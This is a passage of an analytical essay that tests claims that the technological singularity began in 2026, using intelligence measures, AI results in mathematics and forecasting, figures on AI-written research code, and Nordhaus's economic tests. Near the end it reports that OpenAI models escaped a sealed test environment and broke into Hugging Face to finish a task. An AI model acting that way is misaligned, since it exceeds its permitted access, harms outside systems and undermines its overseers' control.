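Whether this looks like an explosion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Hutter gives perfect chess an intelligence I of 1 and supposes that programs approach it steadily. Someone could instead measure 1/(1 − I), which rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 as I goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, and grows without limit as the program approaches perfection. The program plays the same games whichever scale is used. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse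 than a perfect one. The real world is much richer than chess and may have no maximum intelligence. He doubts that people are already close to a maximum, but says he can't rule it out.

### Ratings in games

In a game, the opponent sets the difficulty, and a machine can play other machines when people are no longer good enough. The Elo system, which chess organisations use, gives each player a rating R and predicts what share of the points player A will take from player B:

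expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R of B − R of A) ÷ 400))

In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score is 50 per cent against an equally rated opponent, 76 per cent with a lead of 200 rating points and 91 per cent with a lead of 400. After each game, both players' ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½, which corresponds to a lead of only about 60 rating points, and six games are too few to establish even that lead.

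Ratings can measure skill far above the human level. If one program is rated 400 points above the best human and a second is rated 400 above the first, the second should take 99 per cent of the points against that human, even if the two never play. This assumes that a player's strength carries over from one opponent to the next, which isn't always true. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a Go program much stronger than any professional, by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. Ratings also stop separating players who are close to perfect, since they draw every game, and a chess rating is evidence only of skill at chess.

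### Answers that are easy to check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, so people can verify work that no person could have done. A computer can multiply two large primes instantly but may need years to recover them from their product. In September 2026, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis and Claude factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number set as a public challenge.

Claude's factorisation is certainly correct, but it is poor evidence of intelligence. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Claude adapted decades-old factoring software and ran it on up to 2,048 idle chips for ten days, the equivalent of up to 56 years of work for a single chip. The factors were hard to find mainly because the search was long, and an examiner who sees only the answer can't tell whether finding it took cleverness or just a long search.

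Proofs are more informative because mathematicians usually can't find them by searching harder. Lean's checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, so it can be far simpler than whatever found the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, since a machine could prove something easier that looks similar. The larger drawback is that few fields have anything like Lean. For example, no program can confirm that a peace treaty will hold.

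### Forecasts and scores

An examiner can score a forecast by comparing it with what happens, even if the forecaster understands the world far better than the examiner does. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

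The rule rewards honesty. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the average penalty is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

which is smallest when p equals q. The ceiling comes from chance itself. On the toss of a fair coin, even a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.25.

Chance is also the weakness of this measure, because one outcome proves very little. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Claude put the chance of a proof of this famous conjecture about prime numbers within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent. Claude later recognised that it should have taken the question itself as a hint that a proof might already exist. Even so, the apparent miss doesn't prove that the forecast was poor, because events with a true probability of 0.05 per cent happen about once in 2,000 times. It takes many questions to separate two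 good forecasters, and questions about the distant future can't be scored for decades.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter tried to cover every field at once in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a single number between 0 and 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action on the basis of everything the agent has observed so far.
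- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a maze or a stock market, as long as a computer could in principle simulate it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments have a low K.
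- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. This is a form of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.
- Σ means adding up the results for all such environments.

Take three environments whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.4 contributes

0.25 + 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.3625

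to its total score. A second agent that earns 0.8, 0.8 and 1 contributes only 0.33125. It is far better in the most complicated environment, but that environment counts for little. A single environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and most of what people care about in an intelligent machine is surely more complicated than that.

No person sets the questions or marks the answers, so human ability does not limit what the measure can assess. But nobody can calculate it, because that would require adding up infinitely many environments and knowing K for each. Finding the shortest program means checking that no shorter one does the same job, and some of the shorter ones may run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs eventually stop.

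Testers can approximate the score by sampling environments and estimating their complexity, but the result then depends on the sample and on the programming language in which they measure program length. If switching languages makes an environment's shortest program 10 bits longer, that environment's weight falls by a factor of 1,024.

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, can't be computed either. Hutter infers that intelligence on this measure has an upper limit, which real machines can approach but never reach. A tiny lead near that limit might still decide a competition.

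### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

By any of these standards, the most impressive result of 2026 is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the number of primes up to any point stays close to a predicted value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean.

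The Lean community confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day and expressed "full confidence" in it (quoted in Slashdot, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*, 2026). *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the checks also covered whether the code states the hypothesis correctly. Yates thinks people will remember this as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

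The choice of problem makes the result stronger evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis decades in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. If the problem hadn't been singled out in advance, the AI might have tried hundreds of famous problems and solved an unexpectedly easy one. People also hadn't expected a proof so soon. Shortly before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still predicted one in about 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

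Alpöge did an important part of the work. He writes that he had them combine two ideas in a simpler setting and then guided Claude to the corresponding situation for whole numbers, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". It suggested, for example, how many times to repeat a central construction, a number that grows as the square root of the length of the sum they were studying.

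Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues from this that current AI could not have done it alone. That's a reasonable guess, but Alpöge's guidance doesn't show that Claude would have failed without him or with a less talented partner. In August, Claude had already improved a decades-old result about the hypothesis. Anthropic describes the improvement as an unintended by-product of a request to work on the full problem. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the findings.

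The division of labour matters more for some thresholds than for others. Bostrom's definition requires a single intellect, so Alpöge's contribution weakens the case that the machine meets it. But Vinge lists people working closely with computers as one route to the singularity, so his test would be whether Alpöge and the machine together can do what no person can.

Alpöge and Claude may not be the only ones who can prove the result. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI, though he says it is far from ready and has problems. If he succeeds, Alpöge and Claude will have proved it first, but they will not have done something beyond human ability.

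It is also too early to say whether the proof goes beyond human understanding. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that nobody has read all the code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof's length explains much of this, since reading 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take someone about 24 years of full-time work. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly. If they do, that will show that the proof was understandable but badly presented, which would make it evidence of weak rather than strong superhumanity.

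### Other results in mathematics

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September. The best model had scored about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model. Like the imaginary exam with 100 mathematicians, the test uses problems whose answers the setters already know, and it has reached the same ceiling. Later models can hardly improve on the score, so the test can't show how much better than this a model is.

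Problems that nobody has solved have no such ceiling. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave five AIs a budget of $300 for each problem and no human help, and accepted only proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3 per cent), and the other four solved none.

That result is far below 97.6 per cent, but every human who had tried these problems had failed too. Even at the full budget, the attempt would have cost $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. There is no human score to compare the result with, because nobody has given mathematicians the same 68 problems with the same time and money. The test shows what GPT-6 Astra can do on a small budget without a guide like Alpöge.

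OpenAI's results of October 2026 are better evidence of breadth. The company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9 per cent. The results come from most broad areas of mathematics, and no human mathematician has worked successfully across so many at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. How much people helped is harder to judge, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results.

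### Forecasters and bots

Forecasting covers politics, economics and science, so success at it is better evidence of general ability than a win at chess. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had previously won the contest, which is open to both people and machines.

In a second comparison, Metaculus put a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

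The two results are compatible. The winner of a large contest is usually both good and lucky, so first place doesn't show that AI is better at forecasting than the best people. Averaging a team's forecasts removes much of the luck, so the tie is better evidence. It suggests that AI now matches the best human forecasters but doesn't yet surpass them. The bots make the forecasts, but people still write the questions and build the bots.

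### One field or practically all

None of these results shows superiority in practically every field. The evidence is strongest in mathematics, but some of the same models still fail on questions that most people find easy. Even among AIs, the leader in one field may not lead in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics, but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167.

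Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory, a marvellous feat that didn't carry over to much else. He notes that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and that medicine and business have no equivalent. The comparison somewhat understates the breadth of the 2026 models. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the model that ranks first in mathematics is close to first in software and can also write essays and plan research. But Marcus is right that the proof itself isn't evidence that a model can negotiate a contract well.

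There are two possible reasons why the best evidence comes from mathematics. Developers can train models more effectively where a computer can check the answers, so AI is probably better in those fields. But they are also the fields in which people can recognise answers better than their own. Bauschard mentions a historian who used GPT-6 Astra to name the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes. If the model were better at this than any art historian, only art historians could judge its answers, and they might reject the best ones.

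People could therefore overlook superiority in fields without a reliable way to check answers. This is no reason to assume that it exists, though.

### Whether unrecognised superiority counts

Hutter compares an intelligence explosion that nobody perceives to a tree falling in a forest with no one to hear it. If neither the people outside nor the inhabitants can detect the explosion, it is unclear in what sense it has happened. A threshold that nobody can recognise also cannot be used to date the singularity.

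People can notice the effects of something they don't understand. A trading firm that loses money to the same rival every day knows it is outmatched, even if it doesn't know how the rival wins. Similarly, in one of Hutter's scenarios, the software society needs ever more matter to build computers, so people have to compete with it for resources and will probably lose. They would notice they were losing, whether or not they attributed this to intelligence.

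This is a good reason to take unrecognised superiority seriously as a risk. It helps less in defining the singularity, because the same effects can have other causes. The rival firm may be cleverer, but it may also have faster connections or more money, and a weakly superhuman machine could win by speed alone. Someone who wants a date would do better to define the singularity by a specific effect, such as the first year in which AI solves more open problems in mathematics than people do. Observers could agree on that year even if they disagreed about whether the machines were better in kind or only faster.

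## Judging self-improvement and the speed of change

Some thresholds for the singularity depend on the speed of change, regardless of the level reached. Good's requires machines that keep designing better machines, Walsh's requires intelligence that grows exponentially, and Kurzweil's requires change too fast for people to follow. A single test result can't show any of these has happened, because it measures only the level at one time. An observer needs at least two results to measure the speed of change and three to tell whether it is rising.

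### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that doesn't

Let x be the ability of AI on some scale, and suppose that AI does the research that improves AI. The simplest assumption is that an AI twice as able makes progress twice as fast:

dx/dt = kx

Here dx/dt is the speed at which x rises, and k is a constant. If x starts at x₀, the solution is exponential growth, x = x₀ × e^(kt). x eventually passes any level, but it is finite at any given time.

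Now suppose that an AI twice as able makes progress four times as fast, perhaps because it has better ideas and also tests them more quickly:

dx/dt = kx²

This is easiest to solve by looking at 1/x, which falls at the constant rate k. It starts at 1/x₀ and reaches zero at

t = 1/(k·x₀)

At that moment x becomes infinite, which makes this a finite-time singularity. Before then, x = x₀ ÷ (1 − k·x₀·t).

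For example, if x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, both curves start at the same height and initially rise at the same speed, but the second becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (0.1 × 1) = 10 years.

| Year | dx/dt = kx | dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

The first curve doubles every 6.9 years for ever. The second takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into ten years.

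With any power of x above 1, x reaches infinity at a definite date, but that date can be far away. With x to the power 1.1 and the same starting values, it takes 100 years. After ten years, this curve is at 2.87 and the exponential is at 2.72, a difference of about 5 per cent. No existing measure of AI is accurate enough to distinguish the two curves. With a power below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even though AI is still improving itself.

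Walsh points out that many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which contains no mathematical singularity. His own definition doesn't require faster than exponential growth either. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), and that term describes most of the published trends more accurately than "singularity" does.

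To show that growth is faster than exponential, an observer would have to find doubling times that keep shrinking. One place to look is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives its doubling time as roughly four months, down from seven, and the estimate in November 2026 was 3.6 months. These figures show a real acceleration, but they also fit a single switch from one exponential to a faster one. If each doubling from now on took half as long as the last, starting from 3.6 months, the time horizon would become infinite in just over seven months.

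### How much AI research AI does

Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a broader measure that covers all of the company's research and development. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so it is weaker evidence than an outside audit would be.

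A reader might conclude from these figures that research at Anthropic now goes many times faster. The company's own estimates of the speed-up are much lower, and they shrink as the measure gets closer to actual progress:

| What Anthropic compared | Change it reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output in lines of code | eightfold |
| Productivity, as estimated by 130 employees | fourfold |
| Speed of AI research with and without AI's help | less than twofold |

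According to TokenFeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code*, Anthropic considers the eightfold figure almost certainly too high and thinks the true gain is somewhat less than fourfold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gives the third comparison, from a risk report Anthropic published in August. The company wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

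Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. Suppose a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly, people would still need 74 per cent of the original time, so the whole would go only

1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times faster. The 90 per cent figure gives a similar result once one allows for everything researchers do besides writing code. If coding used to take 30 per cent of their time, and AI now writes nine-tenths of the code instantly, it saves 27 per cent of the time and the work goes 1.37 times faster. The 30 per cent is an invented number, and Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true speed-up could be higher. But people have to supervise the work it does lead, which uses up some of the time saved.

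Some of the remaining work can't go faster. A training run that needs 100 days on the available chips still takes 100 days if AI writes the program for it in a minute. When AI makes code easier to write, people also tend to write more of it, including programs nobody would have bothered with before. These programs raise AI's share of the code without speeding up development of the next model.

Faster research does not necessarily mean faster progress either, because the problems may be getting harder. Walsh quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on the "complexity brake", Allen's term for how scientific questions tend to require more and more specialised knowledge as understanding deepens. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, a laboratory that doubles its research speed each time still makes improvements at the same rate.

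In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

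In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps to build its successors. The two statements are compatible in that sense, because AI can contribute a large part of each year's progress without speeding it up. Something may also have changed in the weeks between the October report and the interview. The October report is the better evidence because it rests on a measured index.

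Others reserve the term for something much more demanding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. It says this hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the last of Anthropic's three scenarios as full self-improvement, with its pace limited only by computing power.

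Good's mechanism also depends on a machine being good at improving how it learns. Walsh argued in 2016 that this is different from being good at a task, and that people had made every improvement to deep learning algorithms through hard work. AI now does some of that work. Anthropic tested one part of the skill by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, The Next Web reports. This is progress at choosing experiments, but a system that always matched human researchers would be no better at research than they are.

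Full autonomy and runaway growth are separate conditions. Even if AI did all the research, progress would slow if each gain were harder to achieve than the last. Progress could also accelerate while people still made a tenth of the decisions. Doubling times are therefore a better test of whether Good's intelligence explosion has begun, and the share of work that AI does is a sign of how those times may change.

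### Nordhaus's tests of the economy

Kurzweil's threshold concerns human life in general, and economic output is one of the few measures that cover most of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed that the singularity has arrived when the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year. At that rate, output doubles in less than four years.

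Fast computers don't produce such growth on their own. Nordhaus argues that the economy needs more than information, since people can't eat the output of their phones. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily firms can replace workers and other conventional inputs with "information capital", such as computers and software, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the price of information capital falls by half relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use 2^1.25 ≈ 2.4 times as much of it relative to labour, so spending on it rises by about 19 per cent relative to spending on labour. If the elasticity is 0.75, they use only about 1.7 times as much, and relative spending on it falls by 16 per cent.

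With an elasticity above 1, information capital therefore takes a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper. In the end it does practically all the work, including the work of producing more information capital. The yearly growth rate is then

h + g × e^(ht)

where h is the rate at which the technology improves and g is the growth that comes from investment at the start. If both are 10 per cent, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year at first, 30 per cent after seven years, 50 per cent after 14 and 90 per cent after 21. This is faster than exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. But output still never becomes infinite on a definite date. With an elasticity below 1, information capital's share shrinks, and even spectacular progress in computing eventually makes no difference to growth.

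In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years. Wage growth did too, reaching 200 per cent a year by year 80, although workers' share of total income fell close to zero.

Nordhaus also mentions a type of model, closer to Good's argument, in which part of economic output goes into research. If doubling research more than doubles the growth of knowledge, growth rates tend to infinity, much as in dx/dt = kx². He says economists have not taken this possibility seriously because productivity growth hasn't accelerated and the model leaves out diminishing returns.

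He then looked for signs of his own mechanism in American data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and the data can't show which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
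| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It does, though the share of computers themselves has fallen lately | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computing appear in other industries | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

Even the positive results put the singularity far away. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of all income. Nordhaus extended the recent trend and found that capital would reach this share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach a similar share of the capital stock.

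He also tested whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest, which would shift the economy towards its most rapidly improving industries. Data on 89 kinds of spending since 1929 suggest a slight shift the other way, which lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* summarises the result as a rejection of four of the six predictions, which slightly overstates it because Nordhaus called one of the four ambiguous. Nordhaus later published the paper in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (2021). According to a commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the published version, there were by then seven tests, of which five failed and two pointed to a singularity more than 100 years away. Another commenter objected that the method uses a small amount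 of fairly short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change.

The age of the data is a more serious limitation for judging claims made in 2026. The figures in the 2017 paper end in 2014 or 2015, before any of today's language models existed, so they are poor evidence about whether the singularity has begun since, although they are good evidence that it hadn't begun by then. Past trends are also a weak guide if the cause of the change is new. For example, capital's share of income could rise much faster than half a percentage point a year once software can do most office work.

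The 20 per cent threshold is easy to check, though, and no large economy is growing at anything like that rate. This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories, because the effect on economic growth could come years later. Axios notes that companies would still have to redesign their workflows and that workers would have to decide when to trust the new systems.

### The claims that it has begun

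In 2026 several technology leaders declared that the singularity had begun or was close. They had different events in mind:

| Who, and when | What seems to count as the singularity | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, January and July | AI that is "superhuman at many things" | Recent advances in AI |
| Demis Hassabis, May | Not stated, and still ahead | None |
| Sam Altman, July | Not stated | A prospect he once joked about has become real |
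| Patrick and John Collison, August | A sharp break in long-run trends | New firms and Stripe's growth |
| Jack Clark, October | AI that drastically speeds up science and technology | Results in mathematics, biology and robotics |

Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, first said in January that "we have entered the singularity", according to Kahn. In late July he gave more of a reason, writing that AI was already superhuman at many things. This is true, but it is a very low threshold. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess in 1997, and pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic before that, so a definition based on this threshold would have to specify how many things are enough. Musk didn't claim there that AI is superhuman in practically every field, as Bostrom's definition requires, or that it can improve itself without people.

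Altman made the remark on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July. According to ABC News, he said that he and his colleagues had once discussed this moment half-jokingly over lunch, and that it had now arrived. He didn't say what had brought it about, and news outlets offered different definitions. Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity' era*, interprets him as referring to a feedback loop in which people increasingly use AI to write software, do research and improve the systems behind future models. This fits Altman's earlier writing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in a 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", Altman argued that the transformation would be gradual and that each new ability would soon seem routine. Such a feedback loop does exist, but the figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind show no clear sign that it has caused runaway progress.

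Altman has since made a weaker claim, saying on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He also said he wasn't very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if "we push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and he called for limits on how fast and how far it goes. He treats full RSI as a decision still to be made, so he evidently doesn't think it has begun. He wants governments to limit how intelligent AI gets relative to people so that people can still predict the future well. By his account, then, the horizon beyond which prediction fails also lies ahead.

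Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, is often listed with the others, but he was forecasting the singularity, not claiming it had begun. Against Moloch's *AI Radar #27* quotes his full sentence, in which he says he thinks people looking back will realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". The word "foothills" places the singularity in the future. IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了"奇点"时代* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the remark to May and adds that he expects AI to bring a transformation 100 times as large as the Industrial Revolution.

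### Stripe's date and its figures

Only the Collison brothers named a day. Stripe (2026) told its investors in a letter of 19 August that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". The version Kahn quotes, in which the world "had entered the singularity", is a stronger claim than the one in the letter. Stripe calls the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, and says it "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the rate at which people create new firms. The company adopted the date as a working assumption for its own planning.

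It also came before most of the evidence in the letter. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison tells an audience that it is day 120 of the singularity. Counting from 1 January, that was 30 April, so he had at most four months of data from after the supposed turning point.

Stripe has since given many figures. The letter compares the first half of 2026 with the same period in 2025, and Kahn reports further figures that the company gave to *Fortune*.

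| Measure | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Stripe's net revenue | up 41 per cent |
| Free cash flow | up 43 per cent |
| Revenue software (Stripe Billing) | up 71 per cent |
| Active loans to businesses | up 49 per cent, to more than 100,000 |
| New sign-ups | up 50 per cent, the largest jump so far |
| Companies formed through Atlas, its incorporation service | more than doubled |
| Revenue of the median new customer at the same stage | up 50 per cent |

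These are impressive numbers for a company of Stripe's size, but payments through Stripe had already grown by 34 per cent in 2025, to $1.9 trillion, according to Stripe's announcement of its previous annual letter. The comparison is rough because payment volume and net revenue are different measures, but a rise from 34 to 41 per cent looks more like a good year than a break in history. The jump in new firms is better evidence of a break.

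Stripe's customers are also not representative of the economy. According to the letter, they grow faster than other businesses partly because innovative firms are more likely to choose Stripe. They include 88 per cent of the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading AI firms, so an AI boom would raise Stripe's revenue even if the rest of the economy did not grow. Companies incorporated through Stripe Atlas now account for more than a quarter of all Delaware incorporations, but some of Atlas's growth may have come from founders who would otherwise have used a lawyer.

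Kahn cites a source outside Stripe that supports part of the story. The Nasdaq Economic Institute analysed census data and found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025 and almost no change in the formation of larger ones. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person do work that used to require employees. People are starting businesses differently, but more tiny firms may add little to total output.

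Stripe's figures also can't show growth close to Nordhaus's threshold. Payments through Stripe equal almost 2 per cent of world output, according to the letter. If they grew by 40 per cent in a year and the whole increase was for new output, they would add 0.8 percentage points to world growth. The real contribution must be far smaller, because many of the payments would otherwise have gone through a competitor and some firms only resell what others make. In the letter, Stripe invites investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, up from somewhat more than $100 trillion today. A tenfold rise takes 78 years at 3 per cent a year and less than 13 at 20 per cent, so whether anyone now working at Stripe will see it depends on growth accelerating, which output data do not yet show.

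The letter also had a commercial purpose. It announced that Stripe was buying OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, for more than $8 billion, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It also presented private ownership as an advantage in such unpredictable times. *The silicon god delusion*, a hostile commentary on the letter, complains that the company states woolly notions as axioms. That criticism is fair about the word "singularity", though Stripe is more open than most about using the term loosely.

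The singularity may well have begun in 2026 by the Collisons' threshold, which is a sharp change in business trends. But railways and the internet also changed how people started firms. The letter gives no evidence on whether AI is more intelligent than people or is improving itself.

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful case that the singularity had begun. He gave a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October and published the text in issue 477 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as a future in which AI systems drastically increase the pace of scientific and technical progress, so that people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had provided convincing evidence of its start.

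He cited as evidence that AI had helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch, identified candidate drugs and operated laboratory equipment remotely. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He considered it most important that much of this comes from the same kind of model, since a general technology that speeds up one science is likely to speed up others.

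This is a good argument that science will accelerate, but Clark's threshold requires that it has already accelerated. He describes the examples as first signs that AI "may be capable of doing science at the frontier", and tells his audience to expect the pace to rise "in the coming years". So he dates the singularity from the first evidence that it is coming, before his own condition is met. In the introduction to the published text, he writes of the "early stages" of the singularity, which is easier to defend.

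Clark's definition also suggests a way to test it. He notes that research productivity has fallen in most countries for half a century, while the number of researchers has grown rapidly. If AI has changed this, discoveries per researcher should rise across several sciences and keep rising. Mathematics probably passes this test for 2026, but a drug that an AI identified this year still needs years of trials before it counts as a success.

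The economic forecast that Clark cited is below Nordhaus's threshold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026) reports that one internal model projected American output of close to $44 trillion by 2030. Output was already above $30 trillion, so this implies growth of at most about 10 per cent a year, half of what Nordhaus requires. IMF staff say in a note that infrastructure and adoption will shape the gains, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026).

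### The researchers who disagreed

Much of the July argument was about a security incident. A few days before Altman's remark, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were looking for material that would help them complete the test.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this wasn't the singularity. Losing control of an AI would be one part of it, he said, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson is right about the incident, but his threshold differs from Good's and Vinge's. An ultraintelligent machine that did only what people asked would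 still satisfy Good's definition, and Good hoped the first one would be docile.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney gave the fullest reply to Altman in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They take two conditions from Vinge, that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and that it repeatedly improves itself, and argue that current systems meet neither.

Riemer and Peter base their argument about self-improvement on the fact that a language model's numerical settings are fixed once training ends, so it can't learn while it runs. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unchanged afterwards. To make a model more capable, people have to start another training run with new data, thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models help by generating training data and writing code, but only within a process that people begin.

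The fixed settings are a weaker objection than they seem, because in Good's argument a machine designs a better machine and doesn't have to change itself. People don't redesign their own brains either, yet each generation of engineers builds better computers than the last. A stronger objection is that people still start and direct the process. Axios agrees that they choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. But this objection weakens as AI takes over more of the work, and Claude's share of research leadership at Anthropic rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months.

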